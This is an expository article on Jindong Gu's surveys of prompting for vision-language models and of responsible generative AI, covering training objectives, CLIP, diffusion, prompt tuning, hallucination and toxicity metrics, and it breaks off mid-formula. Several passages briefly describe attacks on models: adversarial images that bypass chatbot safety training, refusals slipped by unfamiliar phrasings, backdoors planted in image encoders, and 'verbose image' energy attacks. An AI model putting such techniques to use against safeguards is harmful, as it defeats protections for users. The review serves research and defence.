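# Jindong Gu's surveys on responsible generative AI and on prompting vision-language models

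## The two surveys, their author and their use by other researchers

Jindong Gu is a computer scientist at the University of Oxford and Google who works on the safety and reliability of AI systems. He led one survey of research on generative AI, which produces text or images, and wrote another alone. A survey in this field is a long review article that sorts other people's papers by method and problem.

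Gu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering on Vision-Language Foundation Models*, reviewed ways to adapt large vision-language models, which handle images and text together, to new tasks. These methods add hints, called prompts, to a model's input and leave the model itself unchanged. In April 2024 Gu followed with *Responsible Generative AI: What to Generate and What Not*, which he later retitled *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI*. Gu sets out five requirements for a generative model: it should produce truthful content, avoid toxic content (his term for sexual, hateful, violent, self-harm and harassing material), refuse harmful instructions, leak nothing from its training data, and produce output that people can later identify as its own.

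The two papers overlap more than their titles suggest. In the 2023 survey, Gu and his co-authors ended their discussion of each kind of model with what they called responsibility and integrity issues, such as attacks on the model or bias in its results. The 2024 survey is devoted to these issues and also covers text-only models.

### From image classifiers to generative models

Gu trained in computer vision. He took the oral examination for his doctorate at LMU Munich in July 2022, with a thesis called *Explainability and robustness of deep visual classification models* (2022). His supervisor was Volker Tresp, a co-author of the 2023 survey. The thesis covers networks that label pictures: convolutional networks, a design from the 1980s; capsule networks, inspired by the human brain; and vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images. It examines why a classifier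 gives a particular label (explainability) and whether the label stays the same when someone slightly alters the picture to fool the network (robustness). Gu returns to such altered pictures in his later work because they can also bypass the safety training of chatbots that accept images.

In 2023 Gu was a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford in the Torr Vision Group, which Philip Torr leads. The 2023 survey has ten authors, of whom six gave addresses in Munich, two gave addresses in Oxford, and two worked at Google Research. Gu has academic ties to both cities.

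His post at Google is less certain, because the public biographies differ and most are undated. The University of Oxford's profile, *Jindong Gu*, lists him as a Senior Researcher who works part-time at Google as a "Faculty Researcher". On slides from February 2025, he called himself a Faculty Scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. The fullest account, UCSP's *Jindong Gu*, is a biography for a lecture at the Universidad Católica San Pablo in Peru. It lists him as a Senior Research Scientist at Google, where he works on the reliability of AI agents in a team called CAIR. It is probably the most recent of the three, because it describes his work in DeepMind's Gemini Safety team as a past role.

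All these biographies give Gu's aim as building "Responsible AI", by which he means the interpretability, robustness, privacy and safety of systems that see, reason or control robots. For the Future of Life Institute's page *Jindong Gu*, he also explained why he cares about existential safety, meaning the prevention of a catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples humanity. He answered in general terms, discussing public trust, transparency and accountability, and gave his techniques for responsible text-to-image generation as an example from his own research. The example is only distantly related to human extinction, but it reflects the focus of the 2024 survey, whose five requirements concern the content that current models produce.

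### How the models work

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, so that the actual next token in a very large body of text gets a high probability. For a text $x_1,\dots,x_n$, training lowers the sum

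$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Nothing in this sum depends on whether the text is true or harmless. A false sentence that people often write counts as a good prediction.

Inside the model each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and a mechanism called attention lets each embedding draw on the others. The model scores how relevant every token is to every other token. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to one:

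$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}+M\right)V.$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three tables of numbers that the model computes from the embeddings, and $d$ is the length of a row of $Q$. The mask $M$ stops each token from drawing on later tokens, which would reveal the answer during training. It adds minus infinity to the scores of later tokens and zero to the rest. It must be added before the softmax so that later tokens get a weight of exactly zero and the remaining weights still sum to one.

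In what Gu and colleagues call multimodal-to-text generation, a model takes an image and text as input and produces text. A visual encoder puts the image in the same form as the words by turning it into a sequence of embeddings $v_1,\dots,v_M$, so the model can process them together. Older systems first ran an object detector and encoded only the regions it found, so they could miss something important elsewhere in the image. Later systems encode the whole image. Designs also differ in where they combine the image and text. Some use a separate encoder $\mathcal{E}$ to fuse them before a generator $\mathcal{G}$ writes the answer, so the output is $y=\mathcal{G}(\mathcal{E}(x))$. Others, such as DeepMind's Flamingo, feed both directly to the generator, so $y=\mathcal{G}(x)$. A system called PICa avoided combining them by describing the image in words and giving only the description to the language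 model GPT-3.

Image-text matching is a different job. OpenAI's CLIP, the standard example, has one encoder $f_v$ for images and another $f_e$ for text, and it writes nothing. During training it sees a batch of pictures with their captions, and the training moves the embedding of each picture towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. To classify a picture $x$, a user writes one description $t_k$ for each possible label, say "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and compares:

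$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_v(x),f_e(t_k))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(f_v(x),f_e(t_j))/\tau\big)}.$$

The cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and $\tau$ controls how much more weight the best match gets than the others. The descriptions are prompts, so their wording changes the result even though the encoders stay the same.

Text-to-image models run the other way, from a description to a picture, and most of those in the two surveys do it by diffusion. Training starts from a real picture $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

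$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

As the step number $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero and the picture disappears into the noise. The network takes $x_t$, $t$ and an embedding $c$ of the caption, and learns to estimate the noise by minimizing the squared error $\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$. To make a picture, the software starts from pure noise and subtracts part of the estimated noise at each of some tens of steps. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model that much of the research in this area relies on, does all of this on a compressed version of the image and decompresses it at the end. Its first versions used CLIP's text encoder.

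At each step the software usually makes two estimates, one with the caption and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big).$$

A weight $w$ above one makes the picture match the caption more closely. The same arithmetic can steer the picture away from an unwanted concept at many steps during generation. An engineer who wants to keep a diffusion model from producing violent images, for example, can screen the prompt, intervene during generation, or check the finished picture.

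Alignment training comes after the main training run and teaches a language model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. It commonly begins with people writing good answers for the model to imitate. Then people compare pairs of answers to the same request $x$, and a second model $r$, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer $y_w$ above the rejected answer $y_l$. Its training minimises

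$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from zero to one. The minus sign matters, because minimising the same expression without it would teach the reward model to favour the answers that people rejected. Finally the language model trains to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. A refusal that comes out of this process is a learned tendency, like everything else the model does, and a request in an unfamiliar form can slip past it.

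### Reviews without experiments

Both surveys collect results from other papers and report no new experiments. Any number in them is therefore only as reliable as the study it came from, and numbers from different studies may not be comparable.

The word "systematic" in the title of the 2023 survey describes how the papers are sorted. In medicine, the authors who write a systematic review also state which databases they searched, with which terms and up to what date, and by what rule they kept or dropped a paper. The introduction and the taxonomy of the 2023 survey contain no such protocol. In those sections, Gu and his nine colleagues limit their scope to prompting methods that keep the model's architecture as it is, which excludes methods such as LoRA that insert extra trainable parts, but they do not explain how they found their papers. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a missing method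 was rejected or overlooked, and cannot use the number of papers under a heading to measure how active that line of research was.

Gu and colleagues posted the survey on 24 July 2023 and had not revised it two years later. It therefore predates OpenAI's public release, in autumn 2023, of the version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

Gu makes a smaller claim for the 2024 survey. He presents the five requirements as key considerations, which leaves room for others, and argues that they matter in healthcare, education, finance and artificial general intelligence, although the last is not a field of use. *Who is Responsible?* (2025), a later survey of responsible generative AI, includes a table that compares reviews from 2020 onwards, many of them about responsible AI in general. One point of comparison is whether a review classifies risks in a structured way or merely lists concerns. Gu's scheme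 falls somewhere between the two. He lists five requirements but applies each to textual models and then to visual ones, which makes a grid of ten cells that lets a reader compare, for instance, a defence for text with one for images.

### Citations, a reading list and a seminar

Other researchers cite the 2023 survey, but sources disagree on how often. Paperguide, a literature-search site, listed 156 citations in August 2025 without giving a source. Two months later, the site Awesome LLM Papers listed 49. Citation counts do not normally fall, so the lower number must come from narrower coverage or an old count. The higher one would be a respectable total for a two-year-old preprint. Neither number distinguishes papers that build on the survey's division of prompts into readable and learned ones from papers that mention it once in a string of references.

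Gu and his co-author Shuo Chen also maintain a public reading list for the 2023 survey on the code-sharing site GitHub. They arranged it by the survey's categories and included the venue, the year and often the code for each paper. A copy in Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome-Prompting-on-Vision-Language-Model*, part of an index of open-source projects, shows that they added papers from 2024, so the list kept up with the field for a while after the survey was finished. Some papers appear in several categories. For example, one on prompt tuning for many tasks at once is listed under text prompts, visual prompts and prompts that combine the two.

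Readers can bookmark a GitHub project by giving it a star. The list had 161 stars in January 2024. In June 2026 it had 510 stars and contained 115 papers and other resources, according to Context Awesome's *awesome-prompting-on-vision-language-model*, an entry in a directory of such lists. By October 2026 it had 511 stars, according to SourcePulse's *Awesome-Prompting-on-Vision-Language-Model*, with no new stars in the previous thirty days and no changes to the list for about a year. People evidently found the list useful for a time, but the stars don't show whether they used its categories in their own work.

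Gu has made the most thorough recorded use of the 2024 survey. His slides for a February 2025 seminar at the University of Kent, *Responsible Generative AI*, follow the five requirements in order and cite the survey on nearly every page. Of the 25 slides on the requirements, eight deal with harmful instructions, seven with identifiable content and two with the leaking of training data. Fifteen of the 25 concern images, which fits his training.

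In the rest of the seminar, Gu uses the scheme to situate his own group's research. The main example is a method by Hang Li, Gu and others for controlling the images a diffusion model generates. Many diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that compresses the image to a narrow middle layer and then expands it again. The numbers in that layer correspond fairly well to meaningful features of the picture. Gu and his co-authors find directions in the space of these numbers that represent a concept, then add the matching vector during generation to change the image. The slides show the method applied to social bias, sexual content and violence.

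His lecture for UCSP covers similar topics in a different order. He groups them by whether the model generates images from text or text from images, much as the 2023 survey does. For text-to-image models, he discusses how to detect harmful prompts, remove inappropriate content during generation and trace problematic images to their source.

One item on the Kent slides falls outside the five requirements, which all concern the content of the output. Under the heading of new risks, Gu lists a paper he co-wrote on "verbose images", which an attacker designs to make a vision-language model take longer and use more energy to respond. The attack works even if the response is true, harmless and free of private data, because the damage is the extra time and energy used.

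## How prompts adapt a vision-language model

### Hard and soft prompts

Gu and colleagues divide prompts by whether a person can read them. A hard prompt consists of ordinary words. A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors, each the same size as a word embedding, which training adjusts while the model's own parameters stay fixed. The model processes these vectors like any other tokens, but they need not correspond to any word.

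The survey lists four kinds of hard prompt. A task instruction tells the model what to do, and can be as short as "vqa:" in front of a question about a picture. In-context learning puts solved examples before the new case so the model can pick up the pattern without further training. After a few examples, Frozen, an early system of this type, could match two invented words to two kinds of object, but it failed with five of each. Retrieval-based prompting searches a collection for examples or facts that suit the question. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out intermediate steps before its answer.

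These categories overlap. Gu and colleagues write the model's input as $\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{C},x,t)$, where $x$ is the image, $t$ the text and $\mathcal{C}$ the examples, and they write retrieval as a function $\mathcal{C}=\mathcal{R}(x,t)$. As they acknowledge, retrieval is therefore mostly a way of choosing the examples for in-context learning.

They also define chain of thought differently for vision-language models and language models. For vision-language models, they describe a series of prompts, each of which includes the response to the previous one. Microsoft's Kosmos-1, for example, first describes the picture in detail, then receives that description along with the actual task. For language models, they describe the original method, in which a single prompt contains a few worked solutions for the model to imitate. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026),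 a drawback of this method was that users had to write new worked solutions for each kind of task. A later version dropped the examples and told the model to reason step by step.

Soft prompts differ in where the vectors go. Prompt tuning adds them to the input, and prefix tuning inserts them at every layer. Gu and colleagues state the objective of prompt tuning with an unspecified loss. With the usual next-token loss, for prompt vectors $x_p$, an input $x$ and a correct output $y_1,\dots,y_n$, it is

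$$x_p^{*}=\arg\min_{x_p}\;-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta\big(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\,x_p,\,x\big).$$

This is almost the same loss used to train a language model, except that $\theta$ stays fixed and only $x_p$ changes. Improving $x_p$ requires calculating backwards through the whole model to find how a small change in each number in $x_p$ would affect the loss. Training a soft prompt this way therefore requires access to the model's internals, whereas anyone who can enter text into the model can try a hard prompt.

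The survey covers prefix tuning but excludes LoRA, which is somewhat inconsistent because both put trained numbers inside the model. LoRA adds the product of two small trained matrices to a large weight matrix. *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026) describes prefix tuning as extending the trainable parameters across the attention layers. The survey also covers ControlNet, which attaches a whole trainable network to a diffusion model. In practice, whether the survey includes a method seems to depend on whether researchers call it prompting.

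### Classifying a picture with CLIP

Image-text matching shows most clearly what a prompt does. Suppose CLIP compares a picture with "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a car", and the cosine similarities are 0.27, 0.26 and 0.22 (invented numbers). CLIP multiplies each similarity by $1/\tau$, a factor learned in training. Radford, Kim and colleagues capped this factor at 100 in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, and *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives 100 as the value in CLIP's scores.

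| Description | Similarity | Times 100 | Exponential, relative to "cat" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a cat | 0.27 | 27 | 1 | 73% |
| a photo of a dog | 0.26 | 26 | 0.368 | 27% |
| a photo of a car | 0.22 | 22 | 0.007 | 0.5% |

Without the factor of 100, each label would get a probability of about a third. With it, if a change of wording lowered the first similarity by 0.01, cat and dog would be tied at just under 50% each.

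Some wording changes help by removing ambiguity. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Radford and colleagues also point out that CLIP's training captions were usually full sentences. Replacing the label with "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5 points. Other effects are harder to explain. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* that putting "a" before the label raised accuracy by more than five points on another collection of object photographs.

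### CoOp and CoCoOp

Zhou, Yang and their co-authors responded by replacing the words around the label with learned vectors. In their method, CoOp, the description of class $k$ becomes

$$t_k=[V]_1[V]_2\dots[V]_{16}[\text{CLASS}_k].$$

Each of the 16 vectors $[V]_m$ has 512 numbers, so the prompt has 8,192, and all classes share it. Training adjusts these numbers to raise the probability of the correct label on a few pictures per class, while CLIP's two encoders stay fixed. With 16 pictures per class, CoOp beat handwritten prompts by about 15 points on average across 11 datasets. The gain was over 45 points on satellite images but under five on ImageNet. On pictures of food, CoOp did worse than the handwritten prompt, which the researchers attributed to noisy training data.

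They also looked up the real word nearest to each learned vector. A few of these words were vaguely relevant, such as "fluffy" and "paw" for pets, but the full sequences made no sense.

CoOp coped well with unfamiliar kinds of picture. After training on ImageNet photographs, a version with four vectors beat the handwritten prompt in 15 of 16 tests on sketches, artworks and other variants of the same classes. Unfamiliar classes were another matter. In a follow-up, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, split the classes of each dataset in half, trained on one half and tested on both. CoOp again had four vectors, or 2,048 numbers. The average accuracies over the 11 datasets were:

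| Method | Classes seen in training | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with handwritten prompts | 69.34% | 74.22% |
| CoOp | 82.69% | 63.22% |
| CoCoOp | 80.47% | 71.69% |

The two halves differ in difficulty, so the fair comparison is between scores in the same column. CoOp gained 13 points on the classes it was trained on and lost 11 on the others.

CoCoOp, the researchers' remedy, makes the prompt depend on the image. A small network $h$ takes the image's embedding as input, and its output is added to every learned vector, so $v_m(x)=v_m+h(x)$. This recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that CoOp had lost on new classes, but lowered accuracy on the old ones by about two points. The extra parameters do not explain the improvement. When the researchers enlarged CoOp to 60 vectors, which made it nearly as big as CoCoOp, its accuracy on new ImageNet classes was 65.34%, compared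 with CoCoOp's 70.43%.

CoCoOp only partly fixed the problem, as it still trailed handwritten prompts on new classes in seven of the 11 datasets. The gap was large on aircraft models, where CoCoOp scored 23.71% and handwritten prompts scored 36.29%. The comparison somewhat favours the handwritten prompts, because people had tuned them using all the classes, including those treated as new here. CoCoOp is also slow to train, since each image needs its own pass through the text encoder. Gu and colleagues report that CoCoOp improves generalisation but mention neither the remaining gap nor the slow training.

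*MSGCoOp* (2025) presents another method in the CoOp family and describes several others developed since CoOp. One, ProGrad, changes the prompt only in ways that agree with the original CLIP's predictions.

### Visual and joint prompts

A prompt can also be added to the image. Gu and colleagues distinguish patch-wise prompts, which are learned, from annotation prompts, which are visible marks. Visual Prompt Tuning, the best-known patch-wise method, adds learned vectors to the sequence of image patches. An annotation can be as simple as a red circle that directs CLIP towards the object inside it. Annotation prompts also include pairs of example images, such as a photograph and its outline, that show the model which operation to perform.

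Joint methods put prompts in both encoders. The survey calls them coupled if the two prompts depend on each other and decoupled if they do not. It classifies the MaPLe method as decoupled, although it describes MaPLe as linking the two prompts through a "coupling function".

The formulas for these prompts also contain a mistake. The survey's table of symbols uses $v$ and $z$ for image tokens and visual prompts, and $c$ and $t$ for text tokens and textual prompts. The formula labelled textual then contains $v$ and $z$, while the one labelled visual contains $c$ and $t$, and both use the image encoder $f_v$. In the survey's own notation, they should be

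$$\text{visual: } f_v([\{v_i\},\{z_i\}]),\qquad \text{textual: } f_e([\{c_i\},\{t_i\}]).$$

The patch-wise category includes both Visual Prompt Tuning and methods that alter the image's pixels. A newer survey, *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025), separates them, using "visual prompting" only for changes to pixels and "visual prompt tuning" for added tokens. It then sorts each group by whether the prompt is fixed, learned or generated. *Token Coordinated Prompt Attention is Needed for Visual Prompting* (2025) argues that pixel prompts perform worse than added tokens because they play no part in the model's middle layers.

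*Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) instead sorts prompts by location into text prompts, visual prompts and "context prompts", which change the features inside both encoders. The vectors in deeper layers therefore have their own category, which they lack in the 2023 survey's treatment of CLIP.

### Prompts for text-to-image models

Users of a text-to-image model sometimes want a subject that words cannot pin down, such as their own cat. Textual inversion, a method by Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, adds a made-up word $S_*$ to the vocabulary and learns its embedding $v_*$ from three to five pictures. The software puts $S_*$ into neutral captions such as "A photo of $S_*$", adds noise to the pictures and adjusts the embedding until the model removes the noise well:

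$$v_*=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(v))\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy, compressed picture and $c(v)$ is the encoded caption with $v$ in place of $S_*$. The loss is the same one that trained the diffusion model, but only $v$ changes. Afterwards the user can ask for "an oil painting of $S_*$". This prompt belongs to both sides of the survey's main division, because it is a readable sentence with one soft token.

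Each new word took about two hours of training on two graphics processors. Gal and colleagues found that the word captured an object's general character better than its exact shape, and that placing two learned subjects side by side was difficult. Using two or three vectors for one subject did not improve the likeness much and made the scene or style considerably harder to change.

If a user changes "a big red bicycle" to "a big red car" in a prompt, a diffusion model usually produces a completely different scene, even from the same random seed. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) address this problem in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*. They traced the layout of the picture to the model's cross-attention, in which the queries $Q$ come from the image and the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt. The attention weights form a map $M$ of how strongly each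 word affects each part of the picture.

Their software runs both prompts from the same random start. In the early steps, which settle the composition, it replaces the new prompt's map with the old prompt's but keeps the new prompt's values. The old map determines where things go, and the new values determine what they are. If the software does this at every step, the car comes out as a bicycle, so it stops replacing maps at a chosen point. When the user adds a phrase, it copies the maps only for the words that both prompts share. It can also multiply one word's map by a number between −2 and 2, for example to make a ball more or less fluffy.

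The user edits only text, but the method depends on overwriting numbers inside the model. *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) therefore groups it with attention-based editing, which describes it better than prompt engineering does.

### Robustness and bias

Gu and colleagues report mostly favourable results on robustness. In experiments on OFA, a model that generates text from images, prompt tuning gave better protection against deliberately misleading inputs than fine-tuning, which retrains the model's parameters. Longer prompts improved performance up to a point and then harmed it. With CLIP, visual prompt tuning gave better protection than fine-tuning when the training used no text. Other researchers they cite attribute CLIP's robustness to natural variation mainly to the diversity of its training data, which prompts cannot increase.

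Keeping the model fixed also rules out one defence against backdoors. An attacker can plant a backdoor in an image encoder so that a secret trigger produces a chosen output, and classifiers built on that encoder inherit the backdoor. CleanCLIP, a defence in the survey, weakens the backdoor by fine-tuning the model, which prompting avoids. Text-to-image models have a simpler weakness, since changing five characters in the prompt can change what Stable Diffusion draws.

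The survey cites evidence that CLIP is biased, misclassifying people by race and gender. It lists three kinds of remedy: correcting the embeddings of biased prompts, adjusting the model's results afterwards, and adding to the training data. It gives no figures for comparing them. Gal and colleagues tried to reduce bias in generated images by using a learned replacement for the word "doctor" in prompts.

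### Chain of thought and soft prompts since 2023

Gu and colleagues treat chain of thought as an instruction that the user adds to the prompt. Since then, developers have trained models to reason before they answer, so the instruction may no longer be necessary. There is little direct evidence on whether it still helps. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites accuracy up to 36.3% lower for OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview than for GPT-4o on tasks from cognitive psychology. Because these are different models, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the instruction. At most it suggests that step-by-step reasoning can hurt on some tasks. The guide still recommends telling current reasoning models to "think hard", because its authors got more consistent results than when the model decided for itself. This advice concerns how much a model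 should reason, and it comes from work with text.

The evidence on soft prompts is better. In 2023 Gu and colleagues called prompt tuning "largely unexplored" for models that generate text from images. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, tests it on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The task was to find objects in specialised pictures, such as aerial and industrial images, after training on ten examples. With one to three learned vectors (7,168 numbers on average), the model scored 14.2 out of 100 for detection accuracy. It got the same score with the best LoRA setting, which trained 174.6 million numbers, and 11.3 with a handwritten prompt.

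The position of the vectors mattered a good deal. In a preliminary test, vectors placed between the image and the text scored 10.0, while vectors at the start of the sequence, where language-model researchers usually put them, scored 8.4. The usual placement may partly explain why soft prompts had a poor reputation for such tasks.

The same researchers found that the best LoRA setting cut the model's score on general questions about images by 35%, while soft prompting did not lower it. The comparison slightly favours soft prompting, because the model returns to its original state only when the learned vectors are left out, and a user can also detach a LoRA adapter. Results from soft prompting also varied more between training runs. On a robot task that the original model could already do, the soft prompt disrupted the model's behaviour, while LoRA improved it.

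Chudoba, Alyaev and colleagues (2026) compared soft prompts with LoRA on small multimodal models and text-only tasks in *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*. Soft prompts were often the most accurate. On one model, they raised the score on a tool-use test from 6.5% to 94.2%, while LoRA raised it to only 15.7%. On another model, LoRA scored 46.7% on maths word problems, compared with 35.0% for soft prompts.

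Chudoba and colleagues nevertheless describe LoRA as the dominant method in practice. Soft prompts are awkward to deploy because the user's software has to send embeddings where the server normally takes text. Chudoba and colleagues propose instead a learned image sent with every request, which any server for multimodal models can accept. The image slowed the server by 6% to 14%, compared with 13% to 93% for LoRA. Soft prompts are also used when a model must learn a series of tasks. *Prism* (2026), a toolkit for experiments on this kind of learning, includes several variants of LoRA and a method that stores ten learned vectors per task.

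Soft prompts are also becoming easier to read, which weakens the 2023 survey's central distinction between hard and soft prompts. The Carnegie Mellon and Apple team had Qwen3-VL describe the objects it was detecting with the learned vectors in place, then condensed the descriptions into an ordinary instruction. That instruction performed about as well as the best automatic search method for hard prompts, which scored 12.5, so the conversion lost some of the soft prompt's advantage. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) takes a more general approach and trains a separate language model to turn soft prompts into readable ones.

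## Truthful content, toxic content and harmful instructions

The first three of Gu's five requirements concern truth, toxicity and harmful instructions. The other two concern leaked training data and identifiable output.

### Truthful text

Gu separates two kinds of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the model's source, as when a model describes a fence that is not in the photograph. An extrinsic hallucination cannot be checked against the source and may be true. For example, a model's summary of a news article might add the mayor's correct age, which the article never mentions. Gu's own example of an extrinsic hallucination puts a bird in the wrong part of the world, which is simply a factual error. He also cites a division that fits this example better, between output that conflicts with facts about the world and output that strays from the user's instructions or the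 context.

To find an intrinsic hallucination, software can compare the output with the source. An extrinsic one calls for outside knowledge. *FActScore* (2023) describes a method for long texts. Software first splits the text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and then checks each against a chosen knowledge source. The sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes in physics" makes three claims: that she was born in Warsaw, that she won two Nobel Prizes, and that both were in physics. The last is false. For a text $y$ with the set of claims $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

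$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[\,C\text{ supports }a\,].$$

The sentence about Curie scores two thirds, and a biography with seven supported claims out of ten scores 70%. A model's overall score is the average over the questions it answers.

The method counts every claim equally, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists two more assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source does not contradict itself. The score also does not measure omissions. A model that makes three safe claims gets 100%, and questions it declines to answer do not count.

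Where there is no suitable source, a researcher can look for signs of uncertainty in the model's probabilities, though companies often hide those probabilities from outside users. The researcher can also ask the model several related questions and look for contradictions. This catches improvised answers better than firmly learned errors, which the model will repeat consistently.

Gu traces hallucination to the training data, the training methods and the randomness in choosing each token. Alignment training can add to the problem, because people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one. Vision-language models also tend to mention objects that often appear together, whether or not both are in the picture. Some remedies avoid retraining, such as retrieving relevant documents and adding them to the prompt, or shifting the model's internal activations in a direction that correlates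 with true statements.

### Truthful images

For image models, Gu takes truthfulness to mean that the picture matches the prompt. By this standard, a realistic photograph of an event that never happened is truthful if the user asked for it.

Gu cites *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (Conwell and Ullman, 2022), which tested OpenAI's DALL-E 2 on 15 relations. Eight were physical, such as "in" and "under", and seven involved an agent, such as "helping" and "kicking". Combining these with 12 objects and characters gave 75 simple prompts, such as "a box on a knife". The model generated 18 pictures for each prompt, and 169 people each looked at the sets for ten prompts and selected the pictures that matched. On average, 22.2% of raters accepted a given picture, a figure that Gu incorrectly reports as the share of accurate images.

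Agreement varied widely around the average. It was 87% for a child touching a bowl and 11% for a monkey touching an iguana. Conwell and Ullman suggest that the model was reproducing scenes common in its training data and had not learned the relation itself.

Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, repeated the test on DALL-E 3. They had to reword 25 of the 75 prompts, some because OpenAI's content rules blocked words such as "kicking" and "hitting", so a safeguard against toxic images interfered with a test of accuracy. Agreement was higher than for DALL-E 2 on every relation they compared, and for "on", "near" and "in" it rose from less than 40% to above 80%. Agreement fell when they reversed the roles, as in "a rabbit chasing a tiger", and was low for most prompts with two relations. Fu and colleagues attribute the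 failures to how rarely such scenes occur in the training data. Their evidence is thin, since the correlation between a prompt's likelihood, as estimated by a language model, and human agreement was only 0.09.

*Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) shows a similar mistake. Stable Diffusion 3.0, given a prompt for a pigeon with packages tied to its back, drew both but left the packages detached. The researchers picked this example to show what their correction improves, so it doesn't show how often the error occurs. DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.0 are also old models, and newer ones may do better.

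The causes Gu lists include inaccurate captions in the training data and text encoders that represent some concepts poorly. Another cause is specific to diffusion. During training, the network processes real pictures with noise added, but during generation it works on its own partly finished output, so small errors at one step carry over into the next.

### Measuring toxic text

The standard early test was *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a set of 100,000 prompts for a language model to continue. A commercial classifier called Perspective scores each continuation. The score is an estimated probability that readers would find the text rude, disrespectful or likely to drive people out of a conversation, according to *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model.

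The model writes $k$ continuations of each prompt, with scores $s_1,\dots,s_k$. Researchers then report two numbers:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i s_i\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad P\big(\max_i s_i\ge\tau\big).$$

The expected maximum toxicity is the average score of the worst continuation. The other number is the chance that at least one continuation reaches the threshold $\tau$ for toxic text. Both rise with $k$, so two models are comparable only if they generated the same number of continuations. If 2% of a model's outputs are toxic and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one in 25 is $1-0.98^{25}$, or about 40%. At 1% it is still 22%. *GLaM* points out that one toxic suggestion in a hundred would be a serious problem for most applications.

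### Four ways to reduce toxic output

Developers can filter the training data, fine-tune the model on better examples, remove a concept from its parameters, or steer it during generation. Filtering addresses the source of the problem but requires retraining the model, as Stability AI did for version 2 of Stable Diffusion. According to *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2023), filtering may still miss harmful material and can make the model worse.

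Fine-tuning takes fewer resources than retraining from scratch, but it needs suitable data and can damage other abilities. Concept removal is a targeted form of fine-tuning that trains the model to "unlearn" a concept such as nudity. Gu cites studies showing that popular unlearning methods do not remove the concept completely. Steering does not change the model's parameters, so it is easy to add, but anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can just as easily leave it out.

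Gu's own method, from the paper by Li and colleagues, is the form of steering he presented at Kent, which adds a concept's vector to the middle layer of a U-Net. To find the vector for "female", the researchers had Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate 1,000 pictures of women. They added noise to these pictures and asked the same model to remove it, with a prompt that mentioned only a person. The prompt no longer contained the gender, so a learned vector $c$ had to supply it:

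$$c^*=\arg\min_c\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{+},t,\pi(y^{-}),c)\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $x_t^{+}$ is a noisy picture of a woman and $\pi(y^{-})$ is the encoded prompt without the gender. As in textual inversion, training changes only one vector, but this vector enters the image network instead of the prompt. During generation, the software adds $c$ at every step. To produce a balanced set of pictures of doctors, it picks the male or the female vector at random for each picture.

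The researchers tested this on 36 professions, with 150 pictures of each. They measured imbalance as

$$\Delta=\max_k\frac{|N_k/N-1/C|}{1-1/C},$$

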